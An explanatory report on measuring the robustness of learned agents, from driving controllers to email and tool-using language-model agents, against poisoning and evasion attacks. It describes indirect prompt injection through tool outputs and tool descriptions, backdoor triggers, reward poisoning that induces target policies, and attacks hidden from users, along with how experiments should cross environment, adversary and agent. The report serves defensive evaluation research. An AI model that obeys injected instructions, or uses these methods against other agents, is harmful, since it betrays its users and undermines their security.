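# Measuring the robustness of learned agents to data poisoning and evasion attacks

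## Learned agents and the two kinds of attack

A learned agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment using a rule it learned from data or experience. Examples include programs that learned to play Atari games, controllers that steer a car from camera images, and language models that read a person's email and act on it. A poisoning attack corrupts the data, rewards or surroundings from which the agent learns, while an evasion attack changes what the agent observes after training and leaves the agent itself unchanged. Experimenters measure robustness to either attack by running the agent with and without an attacker and comparing the outcomes. Which outcomes to compare depends on how the agent works, and the standard way to describe that comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

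### The loop of observation, action and reward

*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) uses a car that learns to drive as its running example. At each step, the car receives an observation from its sensors, takes an action (turn left, brake, carry on), and gets a reward, which is positive if it has moved closer to its destination and negative if it has hit another car or the guardrail. The action also changes the scene, so the next observation differs from the last.

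A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this loop mathematically. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions u, a transition rule P(s′ | s, u) giving the probability that action u in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s, u), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition rule is also called the dynamics. Most textbooks write a for an action, but this report reserves a for the adversary. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A description of traffic that listed every car's position but not its speed would fail that condition.

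The agent's policy, π, is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does: π(u | s) is the probability that it takes action u in state s. Its return over one episode, say one drive, is the sum of the rewards it collects, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) uses γ = 0.99 for an agent learning the video game Pong, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Papers often leave out the discount when they report test results, so readers may need to check which return a paper means. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), for example, reports the undiscounted total of rewards, averaged over ten episodes.

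A real car has camera images rather than the state itself. A pedestrian behind a parked van is part of the state but doesn't appear in the image. A partially observable MDP therefore adds observations o and a probability O(o | s) of receiving each one in a given state. The policy has to work from o or, as is usual according to Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, from the history of observations so far, and evasion attacks exploit the difference between s and o.

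### The same loop in text

A language-model agent also follows this loop. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe such an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes its output (for instance, by calling a function the model has selected), and puts the results into the next prompt. Suppose a user asks an email and calendar agent how many appointments they have on a certain day. The model receives a system message describing its role and tools, followed by the request. It reasons, calls the calendar tool, reads the result, and then either calls another tool or answers.

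In MDP terms, the state includes the calendar, the mailbox, the files and the tools, as in *ProgAgent* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools. The observation is whatever the tools return. An action is either text or a tool call. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, distinguish the two because only a tool call can fetch information or change the outside world. By contrast, they treat the usual preference training of chatbots as a degenerate, single-step MDP with one prompt, one response and one score.

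Rewards for such agents tend to be sparse. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses only the final reward of each episode as the training objective. If that reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the task success rate. *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment for tool-using agents, determines completion with a fixed function that inspects the agent's answer and the state of the mailbox or bank account before and after the run. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues preferred this to using a second language model as judge, since an attack that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

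### Where the attacks enter

An attacker can interfere with the loop at several points. The table gives an example for each, from the driving task or the email task.

| Point of entry | Example | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A laser blinds the trained car's camera | Evasion |
| Tool output | An email in the inbox contains an instruction to forward the user's security code | Evasion, by prompt injection |
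| Reward | Fake GPS signals credit the learning car with progress it has not made | Poisoning |
| Action | Tampered steering turns the learning car right when it chose left, so it records a false lesson | Poisoning |
| Dynamics | Someone waters the practice track, and the car learns braking distances that are wrong for a dry road | Poisoning |
| Dataset | An attacker slips doctored conversations into the logs on which a developer fine-tunes the email agent | Poisoning |

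The laser and GPS examples come from *The Faults in Our π∗s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), which goes through the components of a learned car in this way. The laser is an evasion attack if the car is already trained, but a poisoning attack if the car is still learning, because the car then learns from false images. Moving real obstacles in front of a trained car is also evasion, since the policy responds to a scene that the attacker composed. Cutting a trained car's brake line fits neither term, because it changes what the car's actions do and the failure does not come from the policy.

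Demontis and colleagues classify poisoners by their goal. Some want to keep the car from ever learning to drive safely, while others want it to learn a policy of their choosing, perhaps only for a few situations. The second group includes those who plant a backdoor, a misbehaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a yellow sticker on a stop sign.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through one channel. Before the model processes a conversation, software joins the system message, the user's request and the tool results into a single sequence of tokens. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only role markers in the sequence, not the model's architecture, distinguish these parts. An email that the agent opens to summarise can therefore contain an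 instruction that the agent follows. When the attacker plants the instruction in material that the agent fetches, the attack is an indirect prompt injection, and the victim is often the agent's own user.

NIST's taxonomy puts evasion under predictive systems and prompt injection under generative ones. Against an agent, however, both attacks change an observation and leave the parameters alone, which is enough to count prompt injection as evasion. By the same criterion, "knowledge base poisoning" is also evasion, despite its name. The attacker plants a document in a database that the model consults while it runs, but the document never alters what the model has learned. Vassilev and colleagues therefore rightly list it among the techniques of indirect prompt injection.

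### Why an agent is harder to test than a classifier

Research on both kinds of attack developed around classifiers, which label one input at a time, so mislabeling one image does not affect the next. An agent's mistake changes the inputs it receives afterwards. If an agent driving a car steers wrongly once, the car can end up on the verge, where the agent may never have driven in training and is likely to make worse decisions.

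The cost of a single mistake has a simple expression. Let Q(s, u) be the expected return from taking action u in state s and following the policy afterwards. If an attacker falsifies one observation at step t, so that the agent takes u′ instead of u, and then leaves it alone, the expected loss of return is

γᵗ [Q(s, u) − Q(s, u′)].

The difference in brackets may be close to zero on an empty straight road and most of the remaining return at a junction. Counting wrong actions is therefore a poor way to measure damage, and a sensible attacker waits for the junction. In their 2018 review, Behzadan and Munir describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which an attacker targeted Atari agents only when they strongly preferred one action over another. This did as much harm by attacking a quarter of the observations as by attacking all of them.

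If u′ equals u, the loss is zero no matter how distorted the image was. Schott and colleagues state more generally that a false observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the decision at that step. This holds for a policy that uses only its latest observation. But an email agent keeps what it has read in its context, so an injected instruction may have no effect when the agent reads it, then change the agent's actions several tool calls later. A test that stops at the agent's next action would miss this delayed effect.

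Poisoning also works differently on an agent that learns by acting, because the agent gathers its own data, whereas a classifier's training set is fixed. Huang and colleagues note that the training algorithm, and even the random initial weights, affect which states the agent encounters. If false rewards teach the car early on to avoid the left lane, it will then collect hardly any experience of that lane, including the experience that would have corrected the mistake. Poisoning is also harder to detect, because the main defense for a classifier's training data has been to look for a shift in its distribution, and a learning agent's exploration shifts the distribution anyway.

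Agents that learn offline from a fixed log of someone else's driving are an exception, as are language models fine-tuned on a fixed set of demonstrations. Their training data does not change in response to what they learn, so a poisoned dataset affects training much as it would for a classifier, although errors still compound once the agent starts to act.

### What to measure

Clean performance is the agent's return, or its task success rate, when nobody attacks it. The loss of return under attack is clean performance minus performance with the attacker present. Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker achieves a stated goal. This rate can be high even when the agent loses no return. For example, an attacker may get the email agent to forward a security code while the agent still completes the user's task.

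Debenedetti and colleagues use three such measures for language-model agents. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves without an attack. For the other two measures, they pair user tasks with attacker goals, which produces 629 test cases from 97 tasks. Utility under attack is the share of those cases in which the agent solves the user's task and does nothing the attacker wants. The targeted attack success rate is the share in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

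Results under attack mean little without results from clean runs for comparison. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes report one minus utility under attack as an "untargeted" attack success rate. The models they tested in 2024 solved fewer than 66% of the tasks without an attack, so an attack that did nothing would still score about a third on that measure. The targeted rate can mislead in the opposite direction, because a low rate can reflect incompetence rather than robustness. More capable models were easier to attack in their tests, possibly because weaker ones often fell for the attacker's instructions but failed to carry them out.

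Measuring an attack's damage as a percentage of return can also mislead. In Pong, the agent gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat, so an evenly matched agent scores near zero without an attack, and a percentage loss is meaningless.

It helps to have one symbol for whatever the experimenter measures. Let Y(e, a, m) be the outcome in environment e under adversary a for agent m, and let a = 0 stand for no attack. If Y is a return or a task success rate, clean performance is Y(e, 0, m), and the loss under attack is

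L(e, a, m) = Y(e, 0, m) − Y(e, a, m).

Y can also stand for the attack success rate, in which case a higher value is worse for the agent. The notation needs all three arguments because the damage an adversary does can depend on both the environment and the agent.

Traffic, policies and training all involve chance, so one run gives one draw of Y, and the quantity of interest is usually an average over many draws. For evasion, m is a finished agent, and each new draw requires one more episode. For poisoning, the adversary acts before the agent is finished, so m must represent the procedure that produces the agent, and a new draw can require a complete training run.

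### From Atari to email

By 2014 researchers knew that tiny changes to an image could fool a deep neural network that classifies pictures. In January 2017 Behzadan and Munir applied the idea to deep Q-networks, which learn an estimate of Q, and showed how an attacker could induce a chosen policy while the agent was still learning Pong. A month later Huang and colleagues attacked finished policies for four Atari games, from three training algorithms. In many cases they cut the agent's score by half or more by changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change too small to survive conversion to an ordinary 8-bit image. Perturbations computed on one policy often worked on another, even one from a different algorithm, so black-box attackers, who cannot see inside their target, could also do harm. By 2021 Demontis and colleagues had classified more than 50 papers on attacks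 and defences. Researchers then began a second line of work, on language models with tools. The attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against the best-performing agents of 2024 in under 25% of cases, and in 8% when a detector was added. In March 2025 NIST's taxonomy still described security research on agents as being in its early stages. In June 2026 Hofer and colleagues reported on automated attacks in which one language model writes injections and revises them according to how the target responds. These succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and about 5% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5. Injections optimised on the small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

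## Why environment, adversary and agent must be varied together

Hofer and colleagues' automated injections worked far more often against a small open model than against GPT-5, so an average over the two wouldn't accurately describe either model. Averages over several environments or several adversaries can mislead in the same way, and statisticians have standard terms for when this happens.

### Main effects and interactions

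The three factors in a robustness experiment are the environment e, the adversary a and the agent m. The environments, adversaries and agents that the experimenter tries are the levels of those factors, and a cell is a combination of one level from each factor. A fully crossed experiment measures Y(e, a, m) in every cell.

The main effect of replacing adversary a with adversary a′ is the average change in Y over all the environments and agents in the experiment:

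Ȳ(a′) − Ȳ(a),

where Ȳ(a) is the mean of Y(e, a, m) over e and m. Main effects of the environment and of the agent have the same form.

There is a two-way interaction when the effect of changing one factor depends on the level of another. For two adversaries and two agents in environment e, this contrast measures it:

I(e) = [Y(e, a′, m′) − Y(e, a, m′)] − [Y(e, a′, m) − Y(e, a, m)].

The bracketed terms are the effects of switching adversaries on agent m′ and on agent m. If the switch affects both agents equally, I(e) is zero. The two-way interaction is the average of I(e) over environments. If I(e) differs between environments, there is a three-way interaction, which I(e′) − I(e) measures.

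Even a simple comparison of how much two agents lose under attack measures an interaction between agent and adversary. If a = 0 means no attack, each bracket is a loss under attack with its sign reversed, and the contrast becomes L(e, a′, m) − L(e, a′, m′). The comparison therefore needs four cells, because both agents must be measured with and without the attack.

Some interactions change only the size of an effect, while others reverse its direction. Suppose a stronger attack raises the success rate from 2% to 4% against one agent and from 20% to 40% against another. The agents interact with the attack when the effect is measured in percentage points, because the rises are 2 and 20, but not when it is measured as a ratio, because both rates double. A reversal is more serious because changing the scale cannot remove it. If m is safer than m′ under one adversary and less safe under another,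 this remains true in points, ratios or any other increasing function of Y.

### What changing one factor at a time misses

To save money, evaluators often pick a baseline cell and change one factor at a time. With two adversaries and two agents, this plan fills three of the four cells, and those three measurements are compatible with any interaction between adversary and agent. Predicting the fourth cell by adding the two separate changes to the baseline assumes that the interaction is zero. With three factors at two levels each, the plan fills four of the eight cells and leaves three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction unknown.

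Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) show how bad the prediction can be in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*. They put the same malicious text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description, which the model reads before deciding which tool to call. The table gives the attack success rate for two of their models, averaged over four sets of tasks.

| Model | Text in tool output | Text in tool description | Change |
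|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% | −48.1 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% | +65.8 points |

Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 54.9% of the time when the attack text was in tool outputs. Moving the text to the tool description cut the rate to 6.8%, and switching the model to Gemini-3-Flash instead cut it to 8.8%. Each change looked protective, but making both raised the rate to 74.6%. Adding the two effects predicts an impossible rate of −39.3%. Adding them on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), which keeps the prediction between 0 and 100%, gives about 0.6%.

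The interaction contrast is 65.8 − (−48.1) = 113.9 points. For these two models, the main effect of position is only about 9 points, because the two large effects are opposite in sign and largely cancel. A tester who crossed both factors but published only the averages would therefore report that the text's position hardly matters.

### One payload in two places, across thirteen models

Those two models are the extremes among the 13 language models that Sakib and colleagues ran on the four task suites of AgentDojo (banking, Slack, travel and workspace), which gives 52 combinations of model and suite. They paired each attack attempt through a tool output with one through a tool description, keeping the user task, attacker goal, payload, software and success check the same. The 6,830 attempts form 403 pairs for each of five models and 175 for each of the other eight.

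On average, the attack succeeded 37.5% of the time in tool outputs and 31.5% in descriptions, a main effect of 6 percentage points. But the models' ranking changed a great deal between these two positions, which Sakib and colleagues call surfaces. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) swapped order. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half would swap. The share of pairs that swapped ranged from 38.5% in the travel suite to 57.7% in workspace.

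Some of these swaps mean little. Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small, for example, differ by less than half a point in tool outputs, so chance could have put either one ahead. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, which were much weaker on descriptions than on outputs, account for 16 of the 35 swaps in the published rates for each suite. Among the other eleven models, 19 of 55 pairs still swap. The correlation between a model's rates on the two surfaces is about −0.1 for all thirteen models and about 0.4 without those two, so the surface still matters for the rest of the panel, though less.

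Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 have a far larger effect on the average risk that a test of tool outputs alone would miss. Sakib and colleagues report a mean gap of 9.1 points between a model's rate on tool outputs and its rate on whichever surface was worse. Without those two models, the mean falls to 2.1 points. The median gap across all the models was 1.4 points, so testing only tool outputs would miss little risk for most models in this panel but a lot for a few.

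A formal test supports the same conclusion as the swaps. Sakib and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with main effects for model, suite, attacker goal and surface, then added the interaction between model and surface. The likelihood-ratio statistic was 1036.4 on 12 degrees of freedom, where chance alone would produce about 12. Their appendix gives 1351.5 on 26 degrees of freedom for the same comparison, but the interaction between 13 models and two surfaces has only 12 parameters. The tiny p-value is also unreliable, because attempts that share a task are not independent. But neither problem could plausibly explain a statistic this large.

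The interaction also varies between suites. The table shows how many points the success rate rose or fell when the text moved from the tool output to the description.

| Model | Banking | Slack | Travel | Workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −48.9 | −92.0 | −34.3 | −17.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | +72.2 | +78.1 | +61.9 | +50.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | +9.7 | −14.3 | −11.9 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | +12.5 | −38.1 | −38.1 | −6.2 |
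| Mistral-Small | +8.9 | −28.0 | +2.9 | +22.9 |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3-Flash each keep the same sign throughout, but the other three models change sign. The two Qwen models differ by 2.8 points in banking and by 23.8 points in the opposite direction in Slack, which gives a three-way contrast of 26.6 points. Its standard error is about 12 points if the attempts are independent, so the contrast is only just distinguishable from zero, even with more than a hundred attempts in each cell. Three-way interactions are harder to estimate precisely than two-way ones because they combine eight noisy cells instead of four.

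Sakib and colleagues also found that, in 76.9% of cases (95% interval 59.6% to 92.3%), a model's weaker surface in three suites was also its weaker surface in the fourth. Testing only the predicted surface raised the measured success rate by 6.6 points over testing tool outputs alone, but the interval for that gain is −1.5 to 18.2 points. The intervals are wide because only thirteen models could be resampled. Predicting a model's weaker surface only from models in other families did worse than always testing tool outputs.

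The biggest limit is that the main experiment used a single payload template. Models differed even more in which attacker goals worked than in which surface worked, so a second template might well produce another pattern. In a small replication outside AgentDojo, with four models and 160 episodes, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1 each remained more vulnerable on the same surface as before. But Llama-3.3-70B, which had been more vulnerable on tool outputs in every AgentDojo suite, was now more vulnerable on descriptions, by 75% to 25%.

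### Other pairs of factors

Testers also find interactions when they vary the origin of the attack instead of its position. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition and tests of whether attacks that beat one model also beat others. In those tests, none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, though they worked 25 to 64% of the time on other weak models. Attacks that had beaten robust models transferred much better to nearly every target. This interaction changes the size of the effect but mostly not its direction, so a tester who collected attacks from a weak model might still rank the agents correctly, but would report a success rate of zero for Claude Opus 4.5. In the full set of transfer tests, 2.5% of the attacks replayed against it succeeded.

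The environment affects which disturbances do the most harm. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested five models on two sets of tasks, introducing non-adversarial faults into the agent's instructions and information. On APEX-Agents, the most damaging location for a fault was the written procedure, and the most damaging type was redundant information. On Toolathlon, the same models' performance fell most when information was missing from the user's request. Someone who had tested only on Toolathlon would have focused on a problem that matters much less on APEX-Agents.

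Varying only one factor can also suggest a cause that isn't there. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long tasks in a command-line environment. Injections succeeded more often against models that took more steps when not under attack, with a correlation of about 0.50. Within a single model, however, the correlation between run length and attack success was about zero. Run length itself therefore does not seem to make the long-running models more vulnerable, although a comparison between models alone could suggest that it does.

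### When can an attacker poison rewards cheaply?

All of this evidence is empirical, but a theorem on poisoning shows why better agents or better attacks need not remove the interactions. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who falsifies a learning agent's rewards to make it adopt a target policy π†. They work with linear MDPs, in which each pair of state s and action u has a d-dimensional feature vector φ(s, u). The expected reward at step h of an episode is φ(s, u) · θₕ for some unknown vector θₕ, and the transition probabilities are also linear in the features.

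Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call an environment attackable for a policy π† if, against every no-regret learner, some small attack makes the learner follow π† in all but a vanishing share of its T training episodes. A learner is no-regret if its average shortfall from the best policy, judged by the rewards it receives, shrinks towards zero as T grows. An attack is small if the total amount by which it changes the rewards grows more slowly than T, so that the average change per episode also shrinks towards zero.

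To decide whether an environment is attackable, one solves a convex program. It looks for false reward vectors θ†ₕ that make ε as large as possible under three constraints:

- In every state s that π† visits, Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ ε + Q†(s, u) for every other action u, where Q† is the expected return under the false rewards. The target action must win by at least ε.
- In those same states, φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s)) · θₕ. The target action keeps its true reward, so the attacker pays nothing when the agent obeys.
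- The length of each θ†ₕ is at most √d, which keeps the false rewards on the same scale as the true ones.

The gap, ε*, is the largest achievable ε. By the theorem, an environment is attackable for π† exactly when ε* is greater than zero.

If the gap is positive, the attacker reports the false rewards whenever the agent departs from π†. Under these rewards, each departure adds at least ε* to the agent's regret, so an agent with total regret R departs at most R/ε* times. Since R grows more slowly than T, the total amount of tampering does too.

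For the other direction, suppose that an attack did succeed by falsifying only a few rewards. The agent would then follow π† nearly all the time and would mostly see true rewards there. A learner that fits a linear rule would learn the true value of the target actions and apply what it learned to other actions with related features. It would keep preferring π† only if its estimates satisfied the constraints with a gap that the program has already ruled out. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues work through this argument for LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm with no special defence against poisoning.

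They call environments where the gap is zero or negative "intrinsically robust". The term is slightly too strong, because finding one no-regret learner that resists is enough to show that an environment is not attackable, and other learners in the same environment may still be easy to poison.

### A case with three arms

With one step per episode, the problem becomes a linear bandit, in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several arms, and an arm with features x gives an average reward of x · θ. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) had already proved the theorem for this case in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*.

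Suppose arm A has features (1, 0), arm B has (0, 1) and arm C has (0.5, 0.5), and θ is (0.2, 0.8). The arms then give rewards of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, and without an attack a learner settles on B.

Suppose first that the attacker wants the learner to pick A. A's reward must stay at its true value of 0.2, which fixes the first component of θ† but leaves the second free. Setting the second component to 0 makes the arms appear to give rewards of 0.2, 0 and 0.1. A then appears best by 0.1, so the gap is positive and the attack requires little manipulation of the rewards.

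Suppose the attacker wants the learner to choose C. The features of C are the average of the other two arms' features, so under any θ† its reward lies halfway between theirs and cannot beat both. The best the attacker can do is a tie, with θ† = (0.5, 0.5) and all three arms at 0.5. The gap is then zero, so no attack that keeps the total change to the rewards small works against every no-regret learner.

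LinUCB, a common linear bandit algorithm, resists the attack here. It scores each arm by adding an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward, then picks the arm with the highest score. The estimate for C is always the average of the estimates for A and B. The bonus is proportional to a norm of the feature vector, so by the triangle inequality C's bonus is smaller than the average of the bonuses for A and B. C's score is therefore always below the higher of the other two scores, and LinUCB never picks C, however large the attack is.

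A learner that ignores the features and keeps a separate average for each arm has no such protection. If the attacker reports a reward of 0 whenever this learner tries A or B, the learner will soon settle on C. The outcome also changes if C's features change to (0.7, 0.7). C's true reward is then 0.7, still less than B's, but θ† = (0.5, 0.5) now makes the rewards of A, B and C appear to be 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, so C appears best by 0.2.

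| Features of C | Arm the attacker wants | LinUCB | Learner with separate averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | C | No cheap attack | Cheap attack |
| (0.5, 0.5) | A | Cheap attack | Cheap attack |
| (0.7, 0.7) | C | Cheap attack | Cheap attack |
| (0.7, 0.7) | A | Cheap attack | Cheap attack |

The features of C belong to the environment, the wanted arm to the adversary and the learning rule to the agent. An experimenter who starts in the bottom right cell reaches the resistant cell only by changing all three factors together. If they changed only one or two, they would find an attack that takes little effort every time, and might naturally conclude that none of the factors matters.

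Wang and colleagues point out that earlier papers had attacked a series of bandit algorithms and always succeeded, but had happened to choose attackable environments. Many had used arms that share no features, so the attacker could lower one arm's reward without affecting the learner's estimate of another. Because these papers did not also test environments that resist attack, vulnerability looked like a property of the algorithms.

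The adversary's access matters too. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) let the attacker change both the rewards and the dynamics in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, and concluded that under mild conditions the attacker could teach any target policy. But we can't attribute the whole difference from the linear result to this wider access, because their environments have a separate reward for every state and action. A false reward for one action therefore does not constrain the others, just as with arms that share no features.

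### Does the theorem predict attacks in simulators?

Real control tasks are rarely linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to find features in which a task looks approximately linear. They applied it to three simulated control tasks from the MuJoCo collection. Because CTRL involves chance, each run produced different features, and the gap was positive in only some runs. For each task, they collected 100 sets of features with a positive gap and 100 without, then ran an attack on each for up to 20,000 episodes. The table shows how often the agent's final behaviour matched the prediction.

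| Task | Behaviour the attacker wanted | Predicted vulnerable and attacked | Predicted robust and resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Run backwards | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | Climb the opposite hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold the pole at 90 degrees | 97% | 93% |

They also checked whether the attacker's spending slowed over time, which the theorem predicts only for vulnerable cases. Spending slowed in all the cases predicted to be vulnerable, and did not slow in 92 to 95% of those predicted to be robust. The theory makes these predictions before any attack takes place.

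It is less clear what these predictions are about. Both columns use the same simulator and differ only in the learned features. Half-Cheetah came out vulnerable in one column and robust in the other, so the experiment does not show that the environment itself is either. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say that the theorem may guarantee nothing about the original task. In a deployed system the features would usually be part of the agent, so this is better evidence about agents with different representations than about different environments.

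They obtained the features by rerunning CTRL with early stopping and hand-tuned settings until they had enough robust and non-robust cases. If the robust cases tended to have worse features, the attacks may have failed because the agent struggled to learn anything, including what the attacker wanted. Comparing the two groups' performance without an attack would settle this.

The measures of success also differ in quality. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues plot how the agent approaches the target policy by computing the distance between the weights of two neural networks. This is a poor measure, because networks with very different weights can behave identically, for example when they differ only in the order of their hidden units. The percentages in the table avoid this problem because they are based on behaviour, but some of the criteria are loose. In MountainCar, the attack counts as a success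 if the car's average position is to the left of its start, whether or not it climbs the hill. In a fourth task, FrozenLake, the attack counts as a success if the agent fails to reach its original goal, which any broken agent would do.

Finally, noise can change the verdict. In a separate test on artificial linear MDPs, adding noise to the rewards hardly affected clear cases, but at the highest noise level the verdict stayed the same in only 60% of cases near the boundary. Even low levels of noise in the features often flipped the verdict, which is a concern for any practical use of the program because CTRL has to estimate the features.

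### Which combinations are worth paying for

Varying environment, adversary and agent together can require many training runs. Five of each make 125 combinations, so a poisoning experiment with ten training runs per combination would need 1,250 runs. Fractional designs, which run a planned subset of the combinations, can reduce that number. Deciding which question the experiment has to answer reduces it more, because most questions depend on only some of the interactions among the three factors.

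*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines model rankings on ordinary leaderboards, where nobody attacks the agents. It analyses 22 benchmarks on which researchers had run language models through different scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. If every model faces the same tasks, a hard task lowers all the scores without changing the ranking. The main effects of tasks and scaffolds therefore cancel when models are ranked, but interactions do not, because they help some models and hurt others.

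The same calculation applies to attacks if adversaries take the place of scaffolds and environments the place of tasks. Suppose that an experimenter ranks agents by their average result over n_e environments and n_a adversaries, fully crossed. The reliability of the ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_me/n_e + σ²_ma/n_a + σ²_rest/(n_e n_a)).

Here σ²_m is the variance of the lasting differences between agents, σ²_me is the variance of the agent-environment interaction, σ²_ma is the variance of the agent-adversary interaction, and σ²_rest covers the three-way interaction and chance. Adding environments shrinks every unwanted term except σ²_ma/n_a, which stays at its full size of σ²_ma if there is only one adversary.

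Hardy and colleagues found this limit in practice. On the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web, the reliability of the model ranking was 0.148, and they estimate that infinitely many similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. No one has published comparable variances for a broad set of attacks, but the swaps between tool outputs and descriptions suggest that σ²_ma can be large.

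| Question | What to cross | What can stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two agents loses less to a known attack in one deployment? | Both agents, with and without the attack | The environment |
| Which agent best resists a class of attacks in one deployment? | Agents with several attacks from the class | The environment |
| Does that ranking hold in other deployments? | Agents, attacks and several environments | Nothing |
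| Does a defence help against more than one route of attack? | The agent with and without the defence, on every route | The environment, if the claim stays within it |
| How often will an attack succeed in use? | Agents with the attacks and environments expected in use | Nothing, and main effects count too |

The row on defences matters because a defence is part of the agent model. Sakib and colleagues tested a defence that repeats the user's request to the model, using three models in the banking suite. It cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks through tool descriptions rose from 51.1% to 54.6%. Testing only attacks through tool outputs would have made the defence look worth recommending.

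Averages of this kind do not measure worst-case robustness. An attacker who can choose will use whatever works best against the particular agent, so the experimenter has to search for a strong attack in each cell rather than rely on a fixed sample of attacks.

A pilot run can help decide which factors to cross in full. For each model and suite, Sakib and colleagues tried using a few matched pairs to pick the weaker surface, then testing only that surface on the remaining tasks. Five pairs recovered about 73% of the difference between testing only tool outputs and testing the surface known in advance to be weaker.

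## Specifying the adversary, the environments and the agents

Every cell in a robustness experiment needs a written description of its environment, adversary and agent. A label such as "black-box attack" is not enough, because one black-box attacker may send the agent thousands of queries while another sends none. The experimenter should write the descriptions before the first trial, to avoid the temptation to adjust the attacker's budget after seeing which budget gives the more striking result.

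### Six fields for the adversary

The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the attacker wants to make the agent's expected return as low as possible, through any behaviour. Other attackers want the agent to take a particular action or follow a particular policy. In *TooBadRL* (2025), the attacker uses a backdoor to make the agent take a chosen action. An attacker targeting a language-model agent usually wants it to carry out a task. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes getting the agent to call a tool that the user never asked for from getting it to call the right tool with the wrong arguments, such as the attacker's account number. Some goals also include concealment. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), the attacker wants the user's request to appear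 to finish normally, because an attack is weaker if the user notices it at once.

The second field is the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adds a setting between these, in which the attacker also sees the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. Researchers use all these terms loosely, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) pointed out, so it is safer to list what the attacker can see.

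Attackers who cannot see inside an agent often train a surrogate, a stand-in on which they can compute attacks. For example, they might train a deep Q-network to attack an agent that learned by a different algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2020), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that this assumes unlimited access to the agent's environment. Their attackers can alter the agent's input but otherwise only eavesdrop. Attackers who see only the game's frames train a model to predict the next frame. Those who also see the agent's rewards can predict future reward, and those who also see its actions can predict its next move. Images computed to fool these models also substantially lowered the scores of Atari agents. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic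 Systems* (2026) prepares with even less access, using only recordings of the task done safely, which need not come from the victim.

For language-model agents, Hofer and colleagues distinguish the attacker's knowledge of the user's task from its access to the model. A single-task attacker knows exactly what the user will ask and what is in the mailbox. A task-universal attacker knows only the kind of work the agent does and has to write one injection that works across many requests.

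More knowledge did not always produce a stronger attack in their tests. On Qwen3-4B, their white-box method, which uses gradients to choose tokens, succeeded 24.1% of the time, about half as often as their black-box attacks. Choosing tokens at random worked about as well as using the gradients. But as *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out, a white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients. The attacker can then run a black-box attack instead, so the best white-box attack cannot be weaker than the best black-box one. A lower success rate in the white-box test therefore shows that the search was poor, not that the agent is robust to white-box attackers.

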